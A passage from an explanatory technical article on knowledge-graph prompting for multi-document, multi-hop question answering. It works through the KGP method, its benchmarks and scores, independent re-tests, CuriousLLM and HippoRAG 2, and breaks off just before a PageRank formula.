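# Knowledge-graph prompting for multi-document question answering, and how graph facts change what a model relies on

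## What is multi-document question answering, and what can a graph add to the prompt?

Multi-document question answering is the task of answering a question that requires evidence from two or more documents. A lawyer does this when a clause in one contract depends on a definition in another. Software now attempts the task with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate text. The software gives the model a *prompt*, which contains the question and any material added to help answer it. Knowledge-graph prompting methods use a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges, to choose or write that material.

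Many of these questions are *multi-hop*: they need a chain of facts, each leading to the next. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*: who is the founder of the company that distributed the film *La La Land*? One document gives the distributor, Summit Entertainment, and a document about Summit gives its founder, Bernd Eichinger. Summit connects the two passages, so it is what Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) call a *bridge entity* in *HotpotQA*. Most of the difficulty comes from the fact that the question doesn't name Summit.

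### Why one search is often not enough

Most systems get documents to the model through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models*, break the basic version into three steps. Before any question arrives, the software cuts the documents into passages and computes an *embedding* for each one, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a question arrives, it fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, or whose keywords match it. Then it puts those passages into the prompt with the question, and the model writes an answer. *Plain retrieval* fetches passages by their similarity to the question, without a graph. It is called *dense retrieval* when it compares embeddings.

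The second step is likely to go wrong on the *La La Land* question. The passage about the film is easy to retrieve because the question contains the film's title. But a typical encyclopedia introduction to Summit Entertainment, the right company, mentions *Step Up* and the *Twilight* films and not *La La Land*. An entry on Black Label Media, a production and finance company that held a 25 percent stake in the film, contains the film's title, the word "company" and a list of founders. It therefore matches the question's wording better, even though it describes the wrong company.

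Real retrievers make this kind of mistake. In an example from *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a search for the paternal grandmother of Princess Augusta of Waldeck-Pyrmont kept returning passages about King George II of Great Britain and Princess Amelia. The passage it needed was about another George II, the Prince of Waldeck and Pyrmont.

Bacellar (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Retrieval*, ties the failure to whether the question names the entity that the second passage is about. "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" names both people, so a single search can find both pages. A question about the nationality of a film's director does not name the director. *StratRAG* (2026), a retrieval test set, shows the same pattern. When limited to two passages, a retriever that combined keywords and embeddings found 67 percent of the needed passages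 for bridge questions and 88 percent for comparison questions, though the test had only 17 comparison questions.

The problem has shrunk since researchers first measured it. Qi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*, ran keyword searches over 5.2 million Wikipedia introductions. They compared the original question with a pair of ideal queries, one per passage, which they built by looking at the passages the search was supposed to find. When each search fetched ten documents, the ideal queries found the first passage about 7 percentage points more often and the second 49 points more often. Bacellar used a modern embedding model and looked only at questions whose first passage the system had already found. Searching with the question's own wording put the second passage in the top five for 86 percent of questions from HotpotQA,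 84 percent from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 64 percent from MuSiQue, three public collections of multi-hop questions. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the newer search still left the second passage out of the top five for more than a third of the MuSiQue questions.

Song and colleagues found that doubling the size of one recent embedding model raised the share of needed documents it found by only one to three percentage points. With the smaller model, searching again with a clue from the first passage raised that share from 64 to 76 percent on MuSiQue and from 73 to 89 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The second search made almost no difference on HotpotQA.

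A graph is one of several ways to reach the second passage. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026) points out that a retriever can use the first passage to form its second query and reach related material without following any stored edge. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) finds that a model that plans repeated searches can partly make up for a missing graph. A graph differs from these methods in that the software works out the link between film and company before anyone asks a question.

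### Triples and subgraphs

The usual way to store such a link is a *triple*, one fact in the form subject, relation, object. Ho and colleagues supply two for the example:

- (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment)
- (Summit Entertainment, founded by, Bernd Eichinger)

The object of the first triple is the subject of the second, so software can get from the film to the founder without comparing wording. Formally, if *E* is a set of entities and *R* a set of relations, a knowledge graph is a set of triples *G* ⊆ *E* × *R* × *E*. Some systems use an existing graph, such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit. Others use software to extract the triples from the documents, which can introduce errors.

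A *subgraph* is the part of the graph that a system selects for one question. The *answer path* is the set of triples that lead from the entity in the question to the answer, here the two above. A subgraph usually also holds other triples, such as those about the film's cast or Summit's headquarters. *Recall* and *precision* measure how good the selection is. Recall is the share of needed facts that the system retrieved, and precision is the share of retrieved facts that were needed. A subgraph with both answer-path triples and eight irrelevant ones has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 20 percent.

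Nodes need not be entities. Wang, Lipka and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Prompting for Multi-Document Question Answering*, use passages, pages and tables as nodes, and connect passages that share keywords or have similar embeddings. "Knowledge graph" covers both designs, and *GraphRAG* covers any system that retrieves through a graph before the model answers. (Microsoft released a system under that same name in 2024; it is "Microsoft GraphRAG" here.)

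*When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the hoped-for benefit of using a graph. Plain retrieval tends to return isolated facts that resemble the question, while following links in a graph can return facts that connect to each other. The paper also cites studies in which GraphRAG did worse than plain retrieval on many real tasks, so the benefit needs to be measured in each case.

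### The graph as an index and the graph as content

A graph can do two different jobs in these systems. One is to serve as an *index* for finding passages. Suppose the software follows the edge from *La La Land* to Summit Entertainment and pastes the passage at each end into the prompt. The prompt then contains two ordinary paragraphs of prose, with no nodes, edges or triples, and it would be identical if a keyword search had found the same passages.

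Now suppose the software pastes the two triples themselves into the prompt. The model has to answer from two terse statements, without the paragraphs they came from. Here the graph is *content*. Content can also be a whole path written out in order, or summaries, which Microsoft GraphRAG writes for clusters of related entities.

Zhang and colleagues use this distinction in their survey and add a third group, hybrids that put both graph facts and passages in the prompt. They place the 2023 method of Wang and colleagues among the indexes, although its name includes the words "knowledge graph prompting".

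Whether a system uses the graph as an index or as prompt content affects what an experiment can show. If an index system answers more questions correctly than plain retrieval, the result shows only that the graph found better passages, not that models reason well over triples or rely on them. Only a system that puts graph content in the prompt can test how a model treats structured knowledge. Even then, several things change at once: the prompt gets shorter, the surrounding explanation disappears, and any extraction error goes straight to the model. Hybrids are even harder to interpret because the model could have taken the answer from either the passages or the graph facts.

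One common practice falls between the two. *Graph-based Approaches and Functionalities in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes systems that turn the retrieved nodes and relations into descriptive sentences, for models that have trouble with graph notation. These sentences still count as content, since the graph decides which facts the model reads and software has rewritten them. But because the model reads prose, evaluating such a system tests the selection of facts more than the notation.

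### Benchmarks and scores

Most of the evidence comes from a few public question sets. HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that paid workers wrote after reading pairs of Wikipedia passages. In its easier setting, the model gets ten paragraphs, including the two needed to answer the question. In the harder setting, the system must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. 2WikiMultiHopQA, by Ho and colleagues, has 192,606 questions that software generated from templates, Wikipedia text and Wikidata facts. Each question comes with the triples that lead to its answer.

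Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built *MuSiQue*, a set of about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, because older sets often let a model skip a step. In one HotpotQA question, the model must name the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Only one person in the supplied text is best known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out who the author is. Such shortcuts help more on longer chains, because a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes three steps only about half the time, while guessing from the last step alone gets no harder. To prevent this, they kept only pairs of steps where a trained model failed on the second step when they hid the answer to the first.

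Another group of question sets uses an existing graph and has no documents. WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA use Freebase, a large public graph whose last data release was in 2016. LC-QuAD 2.0, QALD-9-Plus and KQA Pro draw wholly or partly on Wikidata. These sets suit tests of graph content, but their answer keys are poor. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked samples by hand and judged only 52 percent of the WebQSP answers and 49 percent of the CWQ answers correct. One WebQSP question asks who is president of Peru "now", and the key gives Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. If the sample is representative, a system that scores 80 percent on WebQSP must be matching many answers that they would judge incorrect.

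Two scores appear in nearly every paper. *Exact match* gives a point only if the answer and the reference are identical after a clean-up that removes capitals, punctuation and articles. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. Say the reference is "Bernd Eichinger" and the model answers "the producer Bernd Eichinger". After clean-up the answer has three words, and two of them are in the reference, so word precision is 2/3. Both reference words appear in the answer, so word recall is 1. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum:

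F1 = 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

Exact match is 0, even though the answer is correct. F1 can also give correct answers no credit. Summit had three founders, and "Arnon Milchan", another of them, scores zero on both measures. So does "Australian dollar" when the reference is "AUD", an example from the audit. Small differences between systems' scores can therefore reflect how they phrase an answer. Ho and colleagues also proposed a stricter joint score, which multiplies together the precision of the answer, the supporting sentences and the triples, and does the same for recall, so a right answer with the wrong evidence scores low.

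### What the model already knows

The ordinary scores don't show where an answer came from. A language model can answer some questions with no documents in the prompt, using knowledge stored in its weights, which is called *parametric knowledge*. Wang and colleagues measured this by giving ChatGPT only the questions. Its F1 was 25 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11 on MuSiQue, compared with 60 and 48 when the prompt included the right passages.

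Those numbers are from 2023, and later models know more. The dataset audit found that GPT-4o, with no graph, correctly answered 90 percent of the questions in FreeBaseQA, another Freebase dataset. A graph system could retrieve nothing useful there and still score very well, so a fair test must report the model's score without context alongside its score with the graph.

*Context reliance* is how far an answer follows the supplied context when that context differs from the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, give the example of asking who runs Amazon Web Services. The context names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024, but the model's parametric knowledge points to Andy Jassy, an earlier chief executive. If the model answers "Garman", it relied on the context. If both sources had pointed to Garman, the same answer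 would not show which one the model used.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different faults, which Liu and Roth list separately. An *unsupported answer* has no backing in the supplied context, while a *false answer* is factually wrong. An answer often has only one of these faults. Suppose an extraction program misreads Black Label Media's stake in *La La Land* and records the company as the film's distributor. The graph then leads to Molly Smith, one of Black Label's founders. The table compares two possible answers under the correct context and the faulty one.

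| Triples in the prompt | Model answers "Bernd Eichinger" | Model answers "Molly Smith" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: Summit distributed the film, and Eichinger founded Summit | Supported and true | Unsupported and false |
| Faulty: Black Label distributed the film, and Smith founded Black Label | Unsupported but true | Supported but false |

With the faulty triples, the answer "Molly Smith" is false but faithful to the context, which is what a designer of such systems usually wants from the model. "Bernd Eichinger" is true, but the model can only have got it from its weights or by luck, and a user who checked the graph would find no support for it.

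"Bernd Eichinger" scores a point under exact match in both rows. So when a graph has many errors, a model that answers from its training data can outscore one that answers from its context. Which behavior is better depends on whether the training data or the context is more likely to be right. For a company whose records are newer than the training data, ignoring the context would usually be a serious fault.

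A model can also decline to answer, which avoids both faults but scores nothing on an ordinary benchmark. Trivedi and colleagues made a second version of MuSiQue for this case, pairing each answerable question with a copy whose context lacks some of the evidence. For the copy, the model should recognize that the context is insufficient.

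## How does the original Knowledge Graph Prompting method work, and what did it gain?

Wang and colleagues released Knowledge Graph Prompting, or KGP, in 2023 and published it at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in 2024. They designed it for answering questions about a user's folder of perhaps 10 to 100 documents when only a few parts of the folder are relevant. Before a question arrives, software splits the documents into passages and links related ones. When a question comes in, a small language model, the *traversal agent*, follows the links and chooses which passages to visit. Those passages go into the prompt of a larger model, ChatGPT, which writes the answer.

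Both models are long out of date. The agent in the main experiment was T5, with 0.7 billion parameters, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT is several generations old. The scores are therefore only of historical interest, but the design is still useful to understand. It would also be useful to know which part of the design produced the gain, but this is surprisingly hard to determine.

### Four ways to link passages

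Wang and colleagues used passages of a sentence or two as nodes, averaging about 37 words. They decided against a graph of entities because extracting relations from text was difficult, and because existing graphs mostly covered Wikipedia topics, which is little help with contracts or financial reports. Many later systems do build entity graphs, using a language model to extract the relations. Wang and colleagues tried four rules for deciding which passages to link.

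The simplest rule links any two passages that share a keyword. Software chooses the keywords by TF-IDF, a formula that favors words frequent in one document and rare in the others. It also counts the document's title as a keyword, since many questions are about the subject of a title. The rule works on any kind of document, but it tends to pick up meaningless keywords, which create meaningless links.

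Another rule links each passage to its *K* nearest neighbors, using embeddings from an off-the-shelf encoder. Like plain retrieval, this can miss connections between passages that belong to the same chain of facts but don't resemble each other.

The third rule is meant to fix this by training the encoder with multi-hop dense retrieval (MDR), a method Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2020. For each HotpotQA question, the training pulls the question's embedding toward that of the first passage needed to answer it. Then it joins the question and that passage into one text and pulls the text's embedding toward that of the second passage. Randomly chosen passages serve as wrong answers, which the training pushes away. After training, the encoder should place a passage near the ones that tend to come next in a chain. The drawback is that somebody has to put the needed passages in order to create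 the training data.

The last rule uses a program called TAGME to identify Wikipedia entities, and links passages that mention the same one. Wang and colleagues found TAGME effective but very slow. It usually took more than eight hours to process the passages of 12 Wikipedia documents, or more than two hours with parallel processing. These times seem too long for an experiment that used nearly 2,000 such collections, so they may cover more than one collection. TAGME also can't recognize anything that lacks a Wikipedia page, so it would miss the names of a law firm's clients. All the main results below come from graphs built with TAGME.

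Software extracts pages and tables from PDF files, gives each its own node, and adds an edge from each page to the passages and tables on it. A table node stores the table as plain text with its rows and columns marked, and a page node stores only the page number.

### How the agent chooses a passage

The paper's main example is a question about the birth year of the person who created the current arrangement of the *Simpsons* theme. A keyword search finds a starting passage, or *seed*, which states that the current arrangement, by Alf Clausen, was introduced at the start of season 3. The agent uses the question and the seed to guess the next passage, and writes a sentence describing Clausen as a composer born on April 16, 1941.

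That date is wrong. Clausen was born on March 28, 1941. But ChatGPT never sees the guess. The software uses it only to pick the most similar of the seed's neighbors in the graph, so a wrong guess can still work if it is similar enough to the right passage. Here the closest neighbor is a real sentence with the right date. ChatGPT gets that sentence along with the seed and can answer 1941.

The paper's text mistakenly gives the seed and the second passage in this example the same wording, the sentence with Clausen's birth date. If that were the seed, no search would be needed. The error is also in the published conference version. The seed described above comes from the paper's supplement, which prints the two passages in the right order. The supplement presents them as a sample of the agent's training data, so the agent may have already seen this question and its answer. For that reason, the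 example illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence that it works on new questions.

In symbols, the choice of the next passage is:

*s*ⱼ₊₁ = arg max over *v* ∈ *N*ⱼ of φ( *g*(*X*ᵥ), *f*(*X*₀ ‖ *X*₁ ‖ … ‖ *X*ⱼ) )

*X*₀ to *X*ⱼ are the texts of the passages collected so far, and ‖ means joining them end to end. The formula leaves out the question, but the software puts it before these texts. The function *f* is the agent, which turns all this text into a prediction of what should come next. *N*ⱼ is the set of candidates, the neighbors of passages the agent has already visited, and *X*ᵥ is the text of candidate *v*. The function *g* puts the candidate's text into the same form as the prediction, φ measures how similar the two are, and "arg max" picks the most similar candidate as *s*ⱼ₊₁, the next passage.

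There are two versions of this, depending on *f*. If *f* is a model that writes text, like T5, then *g* leaves the candidate unchanged and φ compares it with the predicted text. If *f* is an encoder like MDR, the prediction is a list of numbers rather than readable text. *g* is then also an encoder, which turns the candidate into a second list, and φ is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

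### The algorithm, step by step

The formula covers one step from one passage, and Algorithm 1 in the paper repeats it for many starting points. The algorithm takes the question *q*, the graph *G*, the agent, a keyword search and a budget *K*, which limits how many passages it may collect.

1. Run the keyword search on *q* to get the seeds, *V*ˢ.
2. Start a queue *P* of paths. At first each path holds a single seed.
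3. Start a second queue, *C*, holding the neighbors of each seed in the same order.
4. Set a counter *k* to the number of passages collected so far.
5. Take the oldest path *P*ᵢ and its neighbors *C*ᵢ out of the queues. Rank the neighbors with the formula and keep the best few, *V*′ᵢ.
6. For each passage *v* that survives, add a new path to *P* consisting of the old path plus *v*. Add the neighbors of *v* to *C*, and raise *k* by one.
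7. Stop when *k* exceeds *K* or the queues are empty. Otherwise go back to step 5.

Because the oldest path always goes first, the software extends every seed by one passage before it extends any of them by two. This is a breadth-first search. In the experiments it began with 10 passages, chose 3 neighbors for each, and stopped there, which gave 30 paths of two passages. (Taken literally with *K* = 30, the counter would reach 31 and stop the search after the seventh of the ten seeds, so the budget evidently applied to paths.)

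Two passages are enough for a HotpotQA question, but some MuSiQue questions need three or four. A two-passage path can't contain all of them, though several paths together might.

### The results

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and 477 from IIRC, whose questions sometimes require arithmetic. Each question had its own set of 12 Wikipedia documents, some needed to answer it and the rest chosen at random. ChatGPT had to answer in fewer than six words.

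Randomly chosen documents should be easy to reject, so this test is much easier than searching all of Wikipedia. Simple searches still failed at times. In one sample prompt, for a question about the car on the cover of an album by the band Earth, the 30 passages include sentences about Clemson football and about an airline during the pandemic. Several others describe the Plymouth Barracuda, but none of the 30 connects that car, or any other, to the album cover.

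The table shows the F1 scores. DPR is a dense retriever whose training ignores the order of the needed passages. IRCoT alternates between searching and writing a reasoning step. The last row shows ChatGPT's scores when it was given exactly the passages it needed.

| What went into the prompt | HotpotQA | IIRC | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30.50 | 13.17 | 25.07 | 10.58 |
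| Keyword search (TF-IDF) | 64.64 | 40.80 | 44.50 | 32.50 |
| DPR | 62.11 | 41.85 | 51.10 | 31.64 |
| IRCoT | 64.12 | 41.65 | 50.17 | 34.21 |
| MDR | 65.16 | 43.47 | 52.44 | 37.03 |
| KGP with T5 | 66.77 | 41.54 | 53.50 | 41.19 |
| Needed passages only | 71.06 | 54.76 | 59.69 | 47.75 |

KGP's largest gain was on MuSiQue, where it beat MDR, the strongest earlier retriever, by 4.2 points, or about 39 percent of the gap between MDR's score and the score with perfect retrieval. It also beat MDR by 1.6 points on HotpotQA and 1.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but scored 1.9 points lower than MDR on IIRC.

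The smaller differences may be noise. With 500 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about two points. Differences between methods are somewhat less noisy than that because every method was tested on the same questions, but the tables have no error bars. The ranking also depends on the measure. On exact match, KGP had a clearer lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA, scoring 39.8 percent to MDR's 36.0, while perfect retrieval scored 40.2. But when a language model graded the HotpotQA answers as right or wrong, plain keyword search scored 76.6 percent and KGP scored 76.5.

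The comparison with the simpler methods is also uneven because the nominal budget of 30 passages wasn't the same for every method. Keyword search and DPR supplied 30 single passages, while MDR and KGP supplied 30 pairs. The pairs overlap, but ten seeds with three neighbors each can still supply up to 40 different passages. The paired passages also arrive side by side, which may make the connection between them easier for ChatGPT to spot. Some of KGP's lead over plain retrieval could come from the extra passages, but its lead over MDR can't, because MDR also supplied pairs.

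Even with perfect retrieval, the MuSiQue score stayed below 48, so ChatGPT often failed when given the right passages. Some of the shortfall must also come from correct answers that were phrased differently. One sample question asks what place lies about 8 miles east of the city where the basketball player Anthony Avent went to high school. The first pair in the sample prompt states that Avent's school was in Newark and that Newark is about 8 miles west of lower Manhattan. In the sample used to demonstrate grading, the answer is "Newark" instead of lower Manhattan, a kind of error that no retriever can fix.

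### How many links should the graph have?

Every rule for linking passages has a setting that makes the graph denser or sparser, such as the number of neighbors *K*. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of density on HotpotQA by finding seed passages with a keyword search, then checking how many of the needed passages were among the seeds' neighbors. Denser graphs covered more of the needed passages but had lower precision, because most of the added neighbors were irrelevant to the question.

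The trade-off is clearest when every passage is linked to every other. In a collection of 715 passages, the HotpotQA average, a passage's neighbors would then include everything the question needs, but if it needs two passages, fewer than 0.3 percent of those neighbors would be useful. Following the links would be the same as searching the whole collection, because the graph would rule nothing out.

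Linking passages by shared keywords never covered more than 70 percent of the needed passages, because passages have a limited number of keywords in common. Linking them by shared Wikipedia entities covered about 95 percent even at the sparsest setting. The entity graphs in the main experiment contained between 20 and 29 percent of all possible links, depending on the question set. For a typical HotpotQA collection, that gives each passage roughly 160 neighbors. The graph therefore rules out around three quarters of the collection, and the agent has to choose among the remaining passages.

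The trained encoder balanced coverage and precision better than the off-the-shelf one on HotpotQA, which it was trained on. On MuSiQue, it had the worst balance of the three rules compared. So what the encoder learned about predicting the next step in a chain did not carry over well to new kinds of questions.

In tests on 100 questions, adding links to the graph also raised F1 until it leveled off, while the time needed to compare candidates kept growing. Removing links did not improve the answers over the range tested, which weakens the case that a graph helps by screening out distractions.

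A related setting is the *branching factor*, the number of neighbors the agent keeps at each step. With a budget of 30 paths, keeping three neighbors allows ten seeds, and keeping six allows only five. Scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue rose with the branching factor and then fell. A few branches give the search more chances to find the second passage, but too many leave so few seeds that it may never find the first.

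### Did the gain come from the graph or the agent?

KGP differs from MDR in two ways. It limits the second search to linked passages, and it has T5 write a guess where MDR compares embeddings. Wang and colleagues also ran the graph search with MDR as the agent, which helps to separate the two. These are the F1 scores:

| Method | HotpotQA | IIRC | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
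| MDR without the graph | 65.16 | 43.47 | 52.44 | 37.03 |
| MDR on the graph | 65.77 | 43.21 | 51.29 | 41.11 |
| T5 on the graph | 66.77 | 41.54 | 53.50 | 41.19 |
| LLaMA (7 billion parameters) on the graph | 66.31 | 42.56 | 52.45 | 40.01 |
| Keyword ranking on the graph | 63.14 | 41.43 | 45.95 | 32.90 |

Running MDR on the graph changed its score by about a point or less on three of the four datasets, and lowered it on two of those. On MuSiQue, the graph raised MDR's score by 4.1 points. Replacing MDR with T5 then added less than 0.1, so KGP got nearly all of its best result without T5.

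The two MDR runs differ in more than the graph, so the graph may not explain all of the difference in their results. Both search twice, use the same kind of encoder, and give ChatGPT 30 pairs of passages. Without the graph, MDR picks 15 first passages by embedding, finds three partners for each, and keeps the best 30 of the 45 pairs. The graph version starts with 10 passages, finds three partners for each, and keeps all 30 pairs. According to Algorithm 1, its starting passages come from a keyword search, not from MDR.

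Any of these changes could matter on MuSiQue. MDR learned from HotpotQA questions, so keyword search may simply have been better at finding the first passage. The density tests also suggest that the graph doesn't explain the gain. Scores in those tests rose and then levelled off as links were added. MDR without the graph in effect searches a graph with every possible link, so removing most of those links seems unlikely to add four points. This evidence is indirect, because the tests used T5 as the agent and only 100 questions. Running MDR with keyword seeds and no graph would separate the effect of the seeds from that of the graph, but the paper doesn't include that run.

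Following the links made very little difference without a trained agent. In the keyword row, the software followed the links but ranked candidates by how well their keywords matched the question. On HotpotQA, this scored 1.5 points lower than an ordinary keyword search of the whole collection, and on the other sets it scored 0.4 to 1.5 points higher.

A trained agent, T5, made a much bigger difference. It beat keyword ranking on the same graph by 3.6 points on HotpotQA, 7.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 8.3 on MuSiQue, but by only 0.1 on IIRC. The important part seems to be that the second search takes the first passage into account, which MDR does with or without a graph.

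The agent did not have to be large, either. T5 outscored LLaMA, a model ten times its size, on every set except IIRC. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues suggested that LLaMA needed more training examples. ChatGPT as the agent also had a lower F1 than T5 on the three sets they tested, scoring 66.6 on HotpotQA, 49.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 38.7 on MuSiQue.

### Questions about pages and tables

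Searching for similar text can't answer some questions. If a user asks how page 1 differs from page 2, the words "page 1" don't describe what is on the page. KGP therefore has a language model first decide whether a question is about a document's structure or its content. If it is about structure, the model extracts names such as "Page 1" or "Table 3", and the software goes straight to those nodes. From a page node, it follows the edges to the passages on that page. For a table, it puts the whole table in the prompt, which failed for long tables because of ChatGPT's input limit at the time.

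Wang and colleagues tested this on PDFTriage, an internal company collection of real questions about document structure, and scored 67 percent. The score probably measures how often the method found the right page or table, not how often it answered correctly, because they list perfect retrieval at 100 percent and ChatGPT is unlikely to have answered every question correctly even then. They had no competing method to compare with because none of the others could handle such questions.

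This is the paper's clearest example of a graph doing what plain retrieval can't. It is also the simplest use of the graph, since the edges record which text is on which page. An ordinary index of pages and tables would hold the same information.

### An independent test

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025) rebuilt KGP and other graph methods and tested them all under the same conditions in *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework*. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. On MuSiQue, KGP scored 17.3 percent and plain dense retrieval scored 17.2. On the other four datasets it finished, KGP scored 2.5 to 6.6 points lower than dense retrieval on the main measure for each. It did not finish HotpotQA within the two-day limit.

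KGP was also much slower than plain retrieval. On one set of multi-hop questions, it took 39 seconds per question, compared with 2.4 for plain retrieval. On another, it took 105 seconds, compared with 1. It also used four to eleven times as many tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and bill a model's work. Zhou and colleagues attribute the extra time and tokens to the agent, which has to run a language model repeatedly before KGP can start answering.

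These results don't show that the original scores were wrong, because the test conditions were very different. The MuSiQue test used one shared pool of almost 30,000 passages instead of 12 documents per question. Llama-3-8B wrote the answers, and methods could select only four items at a time, which leaves little room for a search that relies on many starting points. Two of the sets where KGP fell behind also consist mostly of questions that one or two passages can answer, so following links could add little. But plain retrieval also used a newer embedding model than any in the 2023 comparison, and a better first search leaves less for a graph to add. The later test is probably more realistic for someone choosing a system now.

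### What CuriousLLM changed

The obvious weak point of KGP's agent is that a wrong subject in its guess can send the search to the wrong passage, although a wrong date does no harm. *CuriousLLM* (Yang, Zhu and Zhu, 2024) gives an example. The question is which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*, and the search has already found the dates of *Arthur's Magazine*. The T5 agent guessed a passage about a woman's magazine published in London from 1921 to 1927. This was the right kind of subject, but the country and years were wrong, and the guess did not name *First for Women*. The search missed the passage it needed.

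Their agent instead asks, "When was First for Women Magazine first started?" An encoder trained to match questions with passages then compares the question with the neighbors in the graph. Asking a question lets the agent name what is missing without guessing details it doesn't have. The rest of the method is much like KGP, with an MDR-style encoder linking the graph.

To train the agent, Yang and colleagues made a dataset of about 50,000 examples from HotpotQA. For each question, they held back one of the needed passages and had GPT-3.5 write a follow-up question. In 14.5 percent of the examples, nothing was missing and the correct output was "NA". Learning to write "NA" lets the agent end a search early, which the original agent could not do. They trained only a small set of weights added to Mistral-7B, a larger model than T5, and this took 85 percent less time than training T5 the original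 way.

They repeated the 2023 tests with GPT-4o mini writing the answers, and another language model call judging whether each one was correct. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | HotpotQA | IIRC | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDR without the graph | 70.6 | 31.5 | 44.2 | 32.8 |
| KGP with T5 | 71.6 | 33.3 | 46.8 | 34.0 |
| CuriousLLM, allowed to stop early | 72.2 | 34.8 | 46.0 | 34.8 |
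| CuriousLLM, full search | 73.8 | 36.7 | 49.4 | 36.5 |
| Needed passages only | 81.4 | 64.6 | 69.8 | 53.8 |

With a full search, CuriousLLM beat KGP by 2.2 to 3.4 points on every set. That consistency is encouraging, since any one of the differences could be chance. The reason the answers improved is less clear. The share of needed passages found rose by less than one point on each set, and by only 0.1 on MuSiQue. On MuSiQue, MDR without a graph found slightly more of the needed passages than CuriousLLM did, 47.6 percent against 46.0, but led to fewer correct answers. If better retrieval caused the improvement, the share of needed passages found mostly did not reflect it.

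The same table also provides a partial check on the original experiment. On IIRC, KGP trailed MDR in the original results but leads by almost two points here. On MuSiQue, KGP's lead over MDR in judged accuracy was 2.5 points in 2023 and is 1.2 here. KGP is slightly ahead of MDR on most questions in both sets of results, but the datasets on which it leads differ.

Stopping early made searches faster, with fewer passages visited, but lowered scores by 1.6 to 3.4 points compared with a full search. That drop erased most of the improvement over KGP on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and was larger than the improvement on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The agent sometimes wrote "NA" when continuing to search would have led to a correct answer.

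## How do later systems turn documents into a graph and choose from it?

KGP's agent moves through the graph one passage at a time and runs a language model at every step. Most later systems choose passages in other ways. Some give a few nodes a starting score and use a short calculation to spread it along the edges. Microsoft GraphRAG summarizes the whole graph in advance. Others let the answering model query the graph itself over repeated rounds.

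The systems also differ in what they put in the prompt. HippoRAG 2, LinearRAG, G³RAG and RouteRAG use the graph only as an index and give the model ordinary passages. Microsoft GraphRAG gives it summaries, and Graph-R1 gives it extracted facts. LineageRAG gives it passages along with short quotations from them.

### HippoRAG 2: an entity graph with spreading scores

Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, describe HippoRAG 2, the successor to a 2024 system whose name comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. It builds its graph before any question arrives:

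1. A language model reads each passage and writes triples. The subject and object of each triple become *phrase nodes*, and the relation becomes an edge between them.
2. An embedding model compares the phrases and links any two with a similarity above 0.8. These *synonym edges* can connect documents that use different names for the same thing.
3. The software adds a node for every passage and links it to all the phrases that came from it.

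The paper follows one question through the system: what county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of? Hort is an American soccer player from Montebello, a village in Rockland County, New York. One passage gives his birthplace and another gives the village's county, but the question doesn't name the village. The search goes like this:

1. The software compares the embedding of the whole question with the embedding of every triple and takes the five closest. Here all five are about Hort, and they include his nationality and date of birth.
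2. A language model discards the irrelevant triples. It keeps (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello) and (Erik Hort, born in, New York).
3. The phrases in those triples become *seeds*, the nodes where the search begins. Montebello gets a weight of 1.0, Erik Hort 0.995 and New York 0.989.
4. Every passage also becomes a seed, but with a much smaller weight, its similarity to the question multiplied by 0.05. Hort's own passage gets 0.05. A passage about Horton Park in Minnesota, which has little in common with the question except a similar name, gets 0.031.
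5. The software spreads the scores through the graph and puts the five highest-scoring passages in the prompt.

Step 2 filters the triples because some match a question's wording but don't help answer it. One demonstration in the filter's prompt asks for the birthday of the director of *The Ancestor*. Four of the five candidate triples give the birthdays of other directors, and the model should keep only the one that names Guido Brignone as the film's director. If the filter rejects every triple, the system falls back on dense retrieval. An automatic optimizer tuned the filter's prompt.

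By the end of step 3, the search has reached Montebello from Hort. The 2024 version looked only for the names in the question, so it would have started from Hort alone. Moving away from name matching seems to account for much of the improvement, since going back to it cut average recall on three multi-hop sets from 87 to 75 percent.

### A worked example of personalized PageRank

HippoRAG 2 spreads the scores using *personalized PageRank*, a variant of the formula that Google first used to rank web pages. The formula models a walker who moves around the graph and, at each step, either follows a random edge or jumps back to a seed, choosing heavier seeds more often. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. A passage close to several seeds can therefore score well even if its text doesn't resemble the question.

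The standard formula for the score of a node *v* is:

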